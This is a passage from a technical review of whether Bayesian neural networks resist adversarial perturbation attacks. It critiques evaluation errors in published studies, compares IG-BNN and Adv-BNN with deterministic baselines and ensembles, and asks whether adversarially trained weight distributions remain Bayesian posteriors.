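$$|g(x)-g(x')| \;\le\; k^{D}\,\prod_{l=1}^{D}\mathbb{E}\big[\|W^{l}\|\big]\;\|x-x'\|$$

Here W^l is the weight matrix of layer l, its norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input, and k is 1 for ReLU units. If a network has two layers with expected norms of 3 and 2, an input change of length 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.6. In *Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization* (2021), Zhang and colleagues penalize an upper bound on these expected norms during training.

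Feng and colleagues found that the attack in that paper's code computed its gradient from one randomly drawn network and applied the softmax twice. The PGD step size was also too large for a budget below 1. They give it as 10,000, but the code they reproduce has 100,000. With a step that large, the projection sends each pixel straight to one end of its permitted range. If the budget is 0.16, the change to a pixel can only switch between −0.16 and +0.16 as the gradient changes sign, so PGD amounts to a series of full-size FGSM steps.

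At ε = 0.16, where Zhang and colleagues had claimed the largest benefit, the original code gave 44.2% accuracy under FGSM and 11.4% under PGD. Feng and colleagues used the mean prediction over 20 draws and a step size of a tenth of the budget, and got accuracies of 24.0% and 4.2%. Their results table labels the corrected row ε = 0.10, but their appendix gives 0.16. If 0.10 is right, the correction lowers accuracy by even more than these figures show, because the corrected attack was also given a smaller budget. At ε = 0.3, the correction lowered accuracy under PGD from 3.6% to 0.04%. The original 11.4% was barely above the 10% expected from guessing, so it was already weak evidence of robustness to PGD.

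The prior can have an effect similar to a penalty's. Blaas and Roberts show that under variational inference with independent Gaussian priors, a smaller prior variance lowers the bound above. To test whether it also makes networks more robust, they trained networks with three small hidden layers on 5,000 images and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.1. The figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over five random seeds.

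| Prior variance | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 10.0 | 94.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| MNIST, PGD | 10.0 | 23.6 | 30.9 | 20.5 |
| FashionMNIST, clean | 8.8 | 83.4 | 82.7 | 80.5 |
| FashionMNIST, PGD | 8.8 | 6.2 | 8.3 | 8.8 |

At a prior variance of 0.01, the network learned nothing and gave the same answer for every image, so no attack could change its output. Among the networks that did learn, smoother ones were not reliably more robust. Raising the variance from 0.1 to 1 roughly doubled the measured steepness on MNIST, yet accuracy under attack rose by 7 points. Blaas and Roberts suggest that the margin between the top two classes may also have grown, though they see evidence against this in their own data. Feng and colleagues summarise the paper as a trade-off in which small prior variances give more robustness but a poorer fit, though the results in the table do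 not really support this.

Other priors might do better. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) compared several on a small breast cancer data set. The network with a Gaussian prior had the most unsafe outcomes under attack. The network with a regularised horseshoe prior, which pulls most weights close to zero and lets a few stay large, had the fewest. However, this result is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do to the mean prediction, because the attack was FGSM, run separately on each of 100 posterior draws.

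### Attacks aimed at a different network

Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, reported some of the largest gains in robustness for BNNs without adversarial training. They used a 16-layer VGG network to classify German traffic signs. Under PGD with ε = 0.10, the deterministic version kept 2.4% accuracy, and a version with random weights in every layer kept 77.9%. On satellite images of aircraft, the deterministic network kept 1.8% and the one with random weights in every layer kept 24.5%.

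Feng and colleagues say they could not assess these results because Pang and colleagues released no code. However, the procedure Pang and colleagues describe is enough to explain most of the gap. They generated all the adversarial examples using the deterministic network's own weights and then tested the BNNs on the same images, so the BNNs were tested only against a transferred attack.

Transferred attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks, whether or not the target is Bayesian. The comparison did not include a second deterministic network, trained from another random start, which would have shown how much of the 75-point gap comes from transfer alone. Pang and colleagues state in their abstract that they generated the attacks against a deterministic model. Their results may be relevant to an attacker who has no access to the BNN, but they are not evidence that it withstands a white-box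 attack.

### Rules for testing a Bayesian network

From the faults they found, Feng and colleagues drew up a list of recommendations:

1. Use the strongest attack that suits the model, and attack the loss of the mean prediction.
2. If the network already outputs probabilities, remove the softmax from the attack's loss.
3. Freeze normalisation layers at test time, but leave random components such as dropout switched on.
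4. Watch the gradients throughout the attack, because they should never shrink to zero.
5. Increase the budget to check that the model can be broken, and look for masked gradients. If it holds out, attack a network with fixed weights taken from the posterior.
6. If PGD fails, try a stronger battery such as AutoAttack.
7. Fit the attack to the whole prediction pipeline, including the uncertainty estimate if the pipeline uses one.

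The fifth rule is perhaps the most useful to a reader who can't run the code. With a large enough budget, an attacker can turn any digit into a uniform grey square, so if a model still scores well, the attack must be broken. None of the rules requires a re-test to use the same budget as the result it checks, and their own re-test on MNIST used a different one.

### New tests on three data sets

Feng and colleagues then trained new BNNs with HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, standard variational inference and function-space variational inference. The last method, which they regard as the state of the art for uncertainty estimates, fits the weight distribution by comparing the functions it produces with those the prior produces, instead of comparing the weights.

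The attack was 40 steps of mean-prediction PGD with ten weight draws per step, and each prediction used 100 draws. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST and FashionMNIST and an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10.

| Network | MNIST, ε = 0.3: FGSM | PGD | FashionMNIST, ε = 0.1: FGSM | PGD | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255: FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
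| HMC | 21.4 | 0.6 | 32.8 | 6.7 | – | – |
| Dropout | 10.2 | 0.5 | 18.5 | 5.4 | 26.5 | 4.2 |
| Variational | 2.6 | 0.6 | 14.0 | 5.5 | 37.2 | 5.3 |
| Function-space variational | 41.9 | 0.6 | 23.9 | 5.5 | 43.9 | 5.2 |
| Deterministic | 37.2 | 1.1 | 34.7 | 8.0 | 24.0 | 4.7 |

No BNN was meaningfully more robust than the deterministic network under PGD. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, the deterministic network was slightly more robust than all four BNNs. On CIFAR-10, the two variational methods were ahead of the deterministic network by about half a point, but repeated runs of standard variational inference varied by more than two points.

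Because FGSM is a weak attack, the FGSM columns alone could have led to a different conclusion. On CIFAR-10, function-space variational inference kept 43.9% accuracy under FGSM, nearly twice that of the deterministic network, but the difference almost disappears under PGD.

Arno Blaas's 2021 doctoral thesis had already found no difference in robustness between an HMC network and a deterministic one on MNIST and FashionMNIST. According to Feng and colleagues, it was the first work to give evidence against the robustness of BNNs.

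*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) found that a variational BNN trained on MNIST was also vulnerable to perturbations designed to distort its uncertainty. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* trains its variational BNNs on attacked inputs, in some cases mixed equally with clean data. It tests them with 50-step PGD and with Feng and colleagues' attacks on uncertainty.

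### Smaller budgets

The budgets in the table are standard, and researchers chose them partly because they break ordinary networks completely. They are suitable for testing a claim of strong robustness but less suited to detecting a modest advantage, because every network's accuracy falls to near zero. A BNN could in principle tolerate perturbations twice as large as a deterministic network can and still score 1% at ε = 0.3.

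Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the attacks over a range of smaller budgets. They varied the prior variance, learning rate, weight decay and length of training, and plotted each method's highest and lowest accuracy at each budget. They found that the results depended heavily on these settings and on the random seed, and saw no "marked superiority" of BNNs.

This rules out a large advantage that holds across all reasonable settings, but the spread could hide a smaller one. The spread is also a reason to distrust comparisons at small budgets between one BNN and one deterministic network, since tuning either differently might change which does better.

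### How well HMC sampled the posterior

The theory of cancelling gradients concerns the exact posterior, so HMC is the fairest test of it. Feng and colleagues could only run HMC on a network with about 100,000 parameters, and they say the robustness of larger HMC networks remains an open question. They trained the network on 10,000 MNIST images, discarded 100 draws and kept the next 100. Their appendix gives a clean accuracy of around 96%, while their main results list 99.26%, so the two figures may not describe the same network.

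The quality of the sampling is also in doubt. Each draw used 20 leapfrog steps of size 0.001, for a path length of 0.02. The CIFAR-10 study by Izmailov and others took more than 3,000 times as many steps per draw. If the random pushes have the usual unit variance, a typical weight moves by about 0.02 per draw, and by about 0.2 over 100 draws if successive pushes are independent. The draws may therefore cover only a small part of the posterior, and a defender of the theory could fairly say that the experiment did not test exact Bayesian averaging.

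The same objection applies to some of the evidence in favour of BNNs. Bortolussi and colleagues list ten leapfrog steps of size 0.002 for the large MNIST network whose gradients they studied, so the path length is again 0.02.

### Attacks that need no gradients

If a BNN's gradients are uninformative, an attacker can still search for adversarial examples without them. Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2021) tried three such methods in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*. Wicker and Laurenti had also worked on the paper by Carbone and colleagues, so they were partly testing their own earlier results.

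The first method, zeroth-order optimisation, estimates the gradient from small changes in the BNN's output and passes the estimate to FGSM or PGD. Another method trains a deterministic network to imitate the BNN's predictions, then attacks that network with ordinary gradients.

The third is a genetic algorithm. It starts with a set of random perturbations within the budget and scores each one by how much it raises the BNN's loss. It then picks pairs at random, keeps the better of each pair, combines the winners, changes some of the results at random and repeats the process with the new set. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the best perturbation it has found.

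On MNIST with ε = 0.1, HMC networks kept about 95% accuracy under PGD. The genetic algorithm fooled them on up to 40% of the images they had still classified correctly under PGD, which would reduce the most vulnerable network's accuracy to below 60%. On FashionMNIST with ε = 0.05, the genetic algorithm improved on PGD by up to 30% against HMC networks, but PGD was the best attack on networks trained by other approximate methods.

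Zeroth-order optimisation did about as well as PGD against the HMC networks on MNIST, as expected, since it estimates the same gradient. Attacking through the imitation network worked considerably better than either. That result is hard to reconcile with a mean prediction that is flat around each image. If the imitation's gradients lead to inputs that the BNN misclassifies, the BNN's mean prediction does change in directions that a gradient-based attack can find.

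Yuan and colleagues draw a conclusion more favourable to BNNs. PGD was less effective against networks whose training method approximated the posterior more closely, and the networks trained by the crudest method fell to about 10% accuracy on MNIST. They also point out that even under the genetic algorithm, HMC networks were considerably more robust than deterministic networks usually are.

Both observations are consistent with the theory, but neither is conclusive. PGD ran for only five steps with averaged gradients. A genetic algorithm has to search 784 pixel values almost blindly, so a better attack would probably lower the accuracy further. A gradient-free attack outperforming a gradient-based one is also a standard symptom of gradient masking, whether the gradients cancel between draws or round to zero.

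### The remaining case for HMC

A later version of the paper by Bortolussi and colleagues has new results for networks with a single hidden layer of 512 units. It uses ε = 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on FashionMNIST, with 50 weight draws per gradient and 15 PGD steps. Results are given as percentages.

| Network | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, clean | FashionMNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
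| Deterministic | 98.4 | 33.4 | 89.1 | 41.0 |
| Variational | 97.4 | 50.8 | 86.2 | 58.1 |
| HMC | 91.4 | 86.4 | 82.8 | 63.9 |

These claims are more modest than the original ones. The variational network's accuracy under PGD on MNIST is 43 points below the 93.8% reported in 2020, although the architecture is different. The results also look more credible, because PGD now lowers accuracy more than FGSM does in every row. The HMC chain took 20 steps of size 0.025 per draw, a path 25 times as long as before, so it may have explored the posterior better.

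HMC's 53-point lead on MNIST is the strongest remaining evidence for robustness without adversarial training, but the attack used there averages gradients instead of targeting the mean prediction. Bortolussi and colleagues support the result with a gradient-free attack, zeroth-order optimisation, which Yuan and colleagues had found no better than PGD against HMC networks. The genetic algorithm or an imitation network would have been a harder test.

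The HMC network is also 7 points less accurate than the deterministic one on clean MNIST digits. On both data sets, robustness rises as clean accuracy falls, as one would expect if the Bayesian networks were simply smoother. To test whether smoothness alone explains the robustness, one would need to regularise a deterministic network until its clean accuracy is also about 91%, then attack it with the same budget.

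## Later adversarially trained Bayesian networks, and what a fair comparison requires

After Zimmermann's comment, a new defence of this kind had to show that its gains hold under an attack that averages gradients over the weight draws. Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk*, ran that attack on Adv-BNN and on their own method, IG-BNN. They describe Adv-BNN's improvement over ordinary adversarial training as slight, but report gains of up to 20 points for IG-BNN.

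### Ten weight sets that repel one another

Adv-BNN samples all its weights near a single peak of the posterior, a problem Doan and colleagues call mode collapse. Networks sampled near the same peak probably share most of their weaknesses, so averaging them would gain little. Networks from different peaks may rely on different patterns in the image, so a perturbation that fools one might not fool the others.

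IG-BNN therefore stores ten complete sets of weights and trains them together. It uses Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), a method that Qiang Liu and Dilin Wang introduced in 2016. Each training step first generates an adversarial example x̃ against all the weight sets, then updates every weight set w_i:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta \sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[k(w_j,w_i)\,\nabla_{w_j} L(w_j,\tilde{x},y) \;-\; \frac{\gamma}{n}\,\nabla_{w_j}k(w_j,w_i)\Big]$$

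Here η is the step size, and k(w, w′) = exp(−‖w − w′‖²/2h²) measures how close two weight sets are. It equals 1 when they are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart. The scale h is the median distance between pairs of weight sets.

The term with the loss L makes each weight set follow its own gradient plus a share of the others' gradients. At the median distance, that share is e^(−1/2), or about 0.61. The term with γ pushes w_i away from every other weight set, which is meant to keep the ten from settling on the same peak.

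The repulsion is weak at the published settings of γ = 0.01 and n = 10. Two weight sets at the median distance repel each other with a strength of only about 0.0006/h, and h is large for a big network. If two networks with 15 million weights differ by 0.01 in a typical weight, the distance between them is about 39. At that distance, the repulsion is probably tiny compared with the gradient of the loss, and the ten different starting points may explain more of the variety among the networks than the repulsion does. Doan and colleagues report no test with the repulsion switched off.

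### The penalty on information gain

The "IG" in the name stands for information gain, which is the epistemic uncertainty I(y; w), or how much the weight sets disagree about an input. Doan and colleagues conjecture that a robust network ignores the perturbation and so learns as much from an attacked image as from the clean one. They add a penalty for any difference:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(w_i,\tilde{x},y) \;+\; \lambda\,\big|\,I(x) - I(\tilde{x})\,\big|$$

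They set λ to 5 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on STL-10, so the penalty is strong. Suppose two networks agree on a clean image but assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the true class after an attack. Their average loss on the attacked image is 1.20. The information gain rises from zero to 0.53 bits, or 0.37 nats, the unit of the loss, so the penalty with λ = 5 is 1.84. Training can reduce the penalty by making the networks agree on the attacked image or by making them disagree just as much on the clean one.

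Networks that always make the same predictions incur no penalty. Doan and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on SVGD to keep the weight sets diverse. But separating the weights doesn't ensure that the predictions differ, because reordering a network's hidden units can move its weights a long way without changing its output.

To test their conjecture, they also trained a network on STL-10 to maximise the difference in information gain between clean and attacked images, and its performance deteriorated. This is weak support, since training a network to treat the two differently would probably harm it under any measure of difference.

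### The risk bound

The paper's title refers to a bound on how much an attack can raise the error rate. Let p_c and q_c be the probabilities that one weight set gives to class c for the clean and the attacked image. Doan and colleagues define risk by drawing a label at random from these probabilities. The risks R and R_adv can then differ by no more than the chance that the two drawn labels differ, which is 1 − Σ p_c q_c. Applying Jensen's inequality gives

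$$|R_{\text{adv}}-R| \;\le\; 1-\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\sum_c p_c\log q_c\Big]\Big)\Big]$$

The bound is small when every weight set makes confident predictions that the attack barely changes. So far the argument is sound.

The published proposition then subtracts λ|I(x) − I(x̃)| inside the exponential. That makes the right side larger, so the inequality still holds but is weaker. The bound is tightest at λ = 0, so it gives no reason to add the penalty.

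An appendix gives a supposedly tighter version that uses the KL divergence between the two predictions instead of the cross-entropy. The derivation replaces an upper bound with a smaller quantity, which may not be an upper bound. For example, suppose there are two classes, and every set of weights gives the true class a probability of 0.6 on the clean image and 0.5 on the attacked one. Information gain is zero for both images and the KL divergence is 0.020, so the claimed limit on the rise in risk is 0.02, but the risk actually rises by 0.1. The cross-entropy version gives a limit of 0.5, which is correct but loose.

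Doan and colleagues name one major assumption, that the clean and attacked data have similar distributions. For judging a defence, it matters more that the bound covers only the adversarial examples someone has generated. The bound also limits the gap between the clean and adversarial risks but not their level, so a network that ignores the image has no gap, however high both risks are.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and STL-10

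The experiments copy Adv-BNN's set-up, with a 16-layer VGG network for CIFAR-10 and a smaller one for STL-10. Training used ten PGD steps at ε = 8/255, and the test attack was 20-step averaged-gradient PGD. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Data | Method | Clean | ε = 0.015 | ε = 0.035 | ε = 0.055 | ε = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 80.3 | 58.3 | 31.1 | 15.5 | 10.3 |
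| CIFAR-10 | Adv-BNN | 79.7 | 64.2 | 37.7 | 16.3 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | IG-BNN | 83.6 | 75.5 | 50.2 | 26.8 | 16.9 |
| STL-10 | Adversarial training | 63.2 | 46.7 | 27.4 | 12.8 | 7.0 |
| STL-10 | Adv-BNN | 59.9 | 47.9 | 31.4 | 16.7 | 9.1 |
| STL-10 | IG-BNN | 64.3 | 60.0 | 48.2 | 34.9 | 27.3 |

IG-BNN's headline gain of 20 points is its lead over adversarial training on STL-10 at ε = 0.035. Its lead over adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is 19 points. IG-BNN leads Adv-BNN by 17 points on STL-10 and 12.5 on CIFAR-10.

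The Adv-BNN rows also supply the CIFAR-10 results missing from Zimmermann's re-test. Averaging the gradients on CIFAR-10 cuts Adv-BNN's lead over adversarial training from 14.3 points to 6.6 at ε = 0.035, and at ε = 0.07 Adv-BNN falls behind. The STL-10 figures for Adv-BNN are within about a point of Zimmermann's, which suggests that the two re-tests used similar implementations of the attack.

An ablation on STL-10 separates the effects of the two parts of IG-BNN. At ε = 0.035, replacing Adv-BNN's Gaussians with SVGD raised accuracy from 31.4% to 36.6%, and adding the information-gain penalty raised it to 48.2%. About 70% of the improvement over Adv-BNN came from the penalty. The penalty compares several networks but doesn't require a prior or posterior, so one could add it to any ensemble.

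### Which attacks IG-BNN has faced

The test attack averaged ten gradients per step, and IG-BNN has ten weight sets. If the attack used each set once, its gradient had no sampling noise, and the test avoided the main fault in the original test of Adv-BNN. But the attack still raised the average loss, whereas Feng and colleagues recommend attacking the loss of the mean prediction.

This choice may matter more for IG-BNN than for Adv-BNN, because IG-BNN's weight sets have different weaknesses. Doan and colleagues generated adversarial examples against one weight set at a time, at ε = 0.015, and tested them on the others. Accuracy was 0% on the weight set under attack, while the others still classified the images well. If the 0% covers all the test images, each weight set alone is far less robust than the deterministic baseline, which keeps 58.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at that budget. All of IG-BNN's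 robustness would then come from its weight sets failing on different perturbations. An attack on the average loss has difficulty with this case, because it keeps giving more weight to the weight sets it has already fooled.

Their other checks are of mixed value. Running PGD for up to 100 steps made little difference, and FGSM was weaker than PGD, as it should be. Another test limited the total length of the perturbation (its ℓ2 norm), and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 83.1% at the largest budget, 0.07. But a perturbation of that length, spread evenly over 3,072 input values, changes each by only 0.0013, about a third of a brightness step, and most adversarially trained networks would withstand it.

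Doan and colleagues also ran Square, a gradient-free attack that changes random square patches of an image and keeps the changes that help. At ε = 0.035, it left 78.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 61.3% on STL-10, much more than PGD did. They conclude that useless gradients do not explain IG-BNN's robustness. Lower accuracy under Square than under PGD would have exposed a fault, but the higher accuracy they found is little evidence that PGD was strong. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) includes a face classifier that kept 88.8% accuracy under Square at ε = 0.031 but about 1% under a gradient attack.

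Square is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, the fixed set that *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) starts from. Two others are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. One version increases the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss based on class scores that stays informative when the network is extremely confident. The fourth, FAB, searches for the smallest change that moves an image across the decision boundary. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

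Doan and colleagues don't report results for AutoAttack or for PGD on the mean prediction, though both would be easy to run. With ten fixed weight sets, IG-BNN is a deterministic function, and an attacker could give AutoAttack the logarithm of the mean prediction as the class scores. Applying softmax to those logarithms returns the original probabilities, which avoids the double-softmax error that Feng and colleagues found elsewhere.

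A typical adversarially trained network is only a couple of percentage points less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 45.8% accuracy under their 20-step PGD, and RobustBench lists it at 44.0% under AutoAttack. IG-BNN's accuracy could drop more, since the gradient attacks on it so far have targeted the average loss.

### Other reported gains

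Uchendu, Campoy and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, combined variational inference with DenseNet, an architecture in which each layer feeds many later ones, and added adversarial training. They tested on CIFAR-10 and photographs of aircraft, and accounted for the objection about random gradients by including attacks such as FGSM and PGD with expectation over transformation. The adversarially trained BNN beat its deterministic counterpart in most experiments, often by what they call significant margins.

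They also report that at least one BNN beat the ordinary networks in every experiment. That is a lenient standard, because the best of several BNNs has more chances to win. Their main comparison is between one BNN and one deterministic network, so it can't separate the effect of the posterior from the effect of averaging several networks.

*Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness* (Doan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a malware detector trained with SVGD and adversarial training, but without the information-gain penalty. The detector uses 2,381 numerical features of a Windows program to decide whether it is malicious. The attack was averaged-gradient PGD on these features, and the table gives the percentage of malware detected.

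| Data | Method | No attack | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOREL-20M | Deterministic | 95.4 | 93.3 | 89.9 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 13.3 |
| SOREL-20M | Bayesian | 95.5 | 94.2 | 90.5 | 62.9 | 25.4 | 23.1 |
| EMBER | Deterministic | 86.9 | 82.4 | 79.5 | 64.0 | 51.3 | 42.8 |
| EMBER | Bayesian | 89.2 | 86.7 | 84.8 | 78.0 | 63.1 | 52.6 |

Both networks had adversarial training. On SOREL-20M, which has 20 million samples, the Bayesian detector leads by less than a point at small budgets and by 15 points at a budget of 0.1. In another table in the paper, apparently on the same data, an adversarially trained Bayesian detector scores 70.0% at that budget, compared with 62.9% here. This seven-point difference between two versions of one method is a good reason to repeat each experiment several times.

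The researchers also tested the detectors on working malware files that attackers had altered to evade detection. The Bayesian detector caught 99.9% of them in each of two sets, compared with 92.6% and 91.8% for the deterministic one. However, nobody had tailored these files to either detector, and both sets contained only malware. A detector that calls more files malicious will score higher on such a set, whether or not it is more robust. That tendency probably does not explain the whole difference, because the Bayesian networks also had better detection rates on ordinary files at low false-alarm rates.

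The paper also reports that robustness improved as the number of weight sets grew. An ensemble of ordinary networks might improve in the same way, but the paper's main comparison has only one deterministic network.

In the 2020 paper *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, Bender and colleagues reported better results than Adv-BNN on CIFAR-10 without generating new attacks during training. They also tried adding adversarial examples computed beforehand on a deterministic network. Varying the gradient's direction between weight draws may make a network harder to fool, but it also adds noise to an attack that samples too few draws.

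### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly changed the attack model or the type of predictor, and has not repeated the comparison with deterministic networks. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* draws its training attacks from a probability distribution. One version adds Gaussian noise to a one-step attack and trains on an equal mix of attacked and clean images. On MNIST, it kept 67% accuracy under 50-step PGD with perturbations limited to a total length of 2. A BNN trained on the same mix without the noise kept 14%.

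Both networks are Bayesian, so the 53-point difference is evidence about the noise rather than the weights. The weaker network also looks like a poor baseline. Its clean accuracy was 87%, compared with 96% for an undefended BNN, and Mądry and colleagues had already found that training on one-step attacks can leave a network vulnerable to PGD.

*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) derives robust posteriors mainly for linear models. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) uses a distribution over perturbations and a single set of network weights, so the network is not a BNN, although the title suggests one.

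### Clean accuracy, tuning and repeated runs

A defence can often gain robustness by giving up accuracy on clean images, so a fair comparison holds clean accuracy equal. Zimmermann's retuned baseline, for example, gained three to four points under attack but lost nine points on clean images. A researcher can vary how heavily the baseline weights clean images during training, plot robust accuracy against clean accuracy, and check whether the BNN lies above that curve. IG-BNN has higher clean accuracy than both competitors on both data sets, which counts in its favour.

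Its deterministic baseline is a weaker point. The figures for adversarial training are identical to those Liu and colleagues published in 2018, and baselines have improved since. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first learning rate cut and then falls as training continues. A baseline trained to the end can therefore look worse than one stopped at the peak. Averaging a single network's weights during training also helps, and in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 61.6% to 62.5%.

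*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for a single 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Interpolating between the perturbation budgets in Doan and colleagues' table gives about 36% for their deterministic baseline and about 55% for IG-BNN at the same ε, both under a weaker attack. The two single networks have different architectures, which may explain some of the 14-point gap between them, with tuning explaining the rest. Still, most of IG-BNN's 19-point lead could depend on the choice of baseline.

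Repeated runs show how much results vary with the random seed. The residual network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.20 points over four runs. If two methods each have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and each is run three times, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 points, so a lead of one point could still be luck. Doan and colleagues report no repeated runs of IG-BNN, but its leads are probably too large for ordinary seed variation to explain.

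### The leaderboard

The best deterministic networks on RobustBench far outperform the baselines in these papers. In April 2026, the top entry for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 had 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. It is a very large residual network trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. Most of the other leading entries are wide residual networks trained with tens of millions of synthetic images. With 100 million such images, even an 18-layer network reaches 58.5% robust accuracy.

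AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for deterministic models. The model with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, 75.28%, ranks second on the leaderboard, which ranks models by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. An attack adapted to that model's design reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. Another model's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers added examples transferred from a related network.

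None of the entries is described as Bayesian. This is little evidence about BNNs in general, because RobustBench admits only models with a deterministic forward pass, which excludes networks that draw new weights for each prediction. IG-BNN would qualify because it uses ten fixed sets of weights. Three entries use ensembles. Two of these, ranked sixth and eighth, pair a robust network with a second one to recover clean accuracy. Both reach about 95% clean accuracy, with robust accuracy of 69.7% and 68.1% respectively.

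### An ensemble with the same number of weight sets

IG-BNN has ten times as many weights as its deterministic baseline and averages ten predictions. Either difference might increase robustness without any Bayesian inference. The natural control is an ensemble of ten adversarially trained deterministic networks with the same architecture.

Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, ran most of the necessary comparisons for ensembles of two networks. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 500 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. In one condition, they trained two networks separately and averaged their predictions afterwards. In another, they trained the pair as a single model, using the mean prediction for each training attack and each update.

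| Change | Effect it measures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One network to one of about twice the size | Added capacity | 44% to 47% |
| One network to two trained separately | Averaging, with added capacity | 44% to 47% |
| Two trained separately to two trained jointly | Joint adversarial training | 47% to 52% |
| Joint ensemble to a BNN with as many weight sets | Bayesian inference | Not tested |

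Averaging two separately trained networks did no better than enlarging one. Joint training added five more points of accuracy under attack and raised clean accuracy from 84% for the single network to 87% for the joint pair. Like IG-BNN, an ensemble without a posterior can therefore improve on a single network both with and without an attack.

The members of a joint ensemble can also be weak individually. Grefenstette and colleagues attacked the four members of a larger ensemble one at a time, and their accuracies ranged from 23.7% to 43.9%. Together, the four kept 49.7% accuracy under the strongest attack. IG-BNN's weight sets, which are also trained on attacks against the whole group, seem to show a more extreme form of this pattern.

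Accuracy under 20-step PGD stayed at 52% when the number of jointly trained networks rose from two to four, so these results don't imply that ten networks would gain 20 points. IG-BNN's lead might therefore come partly from something other than ordinary ensembling, and the ablation suggests that the information-gain penalty is the most likely source.

Matching the number of weight sets is harder for a Gaussian posterior, because it can supply any number of draws. Adv-BNN needs only as much memory as two networks, but averaging 40 draws for a prediction takes as much computation as running 40 networks. A fair test would compare Adv-BNN with two ensembles, one with equal memory and one with equal computation.

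A defender of the Bayesian view could reply that an ensemble is a rough form of Bayesian averaging. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest this, "very loosely speaking", treating the random starting weights as samples from the prior. Izmailov and colleagues' comparison with HMC supports it to some extent, since deep ensembles matched the HMC predictions better than standard variational inference did. If so, a strong ensemble is evidence for averaging over plausible networks, but it also removes the reason to prefer a method such as SVGD unless that method outperforms the ensemble.

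Doan and colleagues compared IG-BNN only with single deterministic networks and other BNNs. The decisive comparison would be with ten jointly trained networks that have the same information-gain penalty but no repulsion, under mean-prediction PGD and AutoAttack.

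## Whether an adversarially trained posterior is still Bayesian

Feng and colleagues also object that in Adv-BNN and IG-BNN, the training images change along with the weights, so the resulting distribution over weights no longer approximates a posterior. Measuring accuracy cannot settle this objection. If they are right, the trained networks are random ensembles, and the networks' uncertainty has no Bayesian interpretation.

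### Why the ELBO needs fixed data

Maximising the ELBO brings q closer to the posterior only while log p(D) is constant, which requires fixed data. Write X for all the training inputs, Y for their labels and δ for the attacker's perturbations. With the attacked inputs, the ELBO becomes

$$F(q,\delta) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(Y \mid X+\delta, w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w)\big) = \log p(Y \mid X+\delta) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w \mid X+\delta, Y)\big)$$

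If δ is fixed, the log evidence on the right is constant, and maximising F still finds a posterior, though one for the attacked images. But adversarial training recomputes δ whenever q changes, so both terms on the right change. Suppose the log evidence is −100 and the divergence is 5, so F is −105. After a training step and a new attack, the log evidence might be −95 and the divergence 8. F has then risen to −103, although q is farther from the posterior for the attacked images it is trained on.

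Even if the attacks stopped changing, q would approximate the posterior for the final attacked images, not for the clean data. IG-BNN's penalty on information gain moves the optimum again, as does the factor of 1/50 that Adv-BNN puts on the KL term for STL-10. The latter would move it even without an attack.

The exact posterior can't be computed for any BNN of useful size, with or without adversarial training. But ordinary variational inference targets the posterior, so a more flexible q can come closer to it. In adversarial training, a more flexible q comes closer to some other distribution, and anyone using these methods has to explain what that distribution means.

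The main loss is that the uncertainty estimates no longer have their usual Bayesian meaning. If the prior and likelihood are right, exact Bayesian inference gives 90% intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time, averaged over the prior. Adversarial training removes that guarantee. It need not reduce accuracy, because a mean prediction can be robust whatever distribution the weights come from. The objection therefore does not change the measured robustness of Adv-BNN and IG-BNN. However, Feng and colleagues point out that the work on adversarially trained BNNs had tested only accuracy, not the uncertainty estimates.

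### Alternating between attacks and weights

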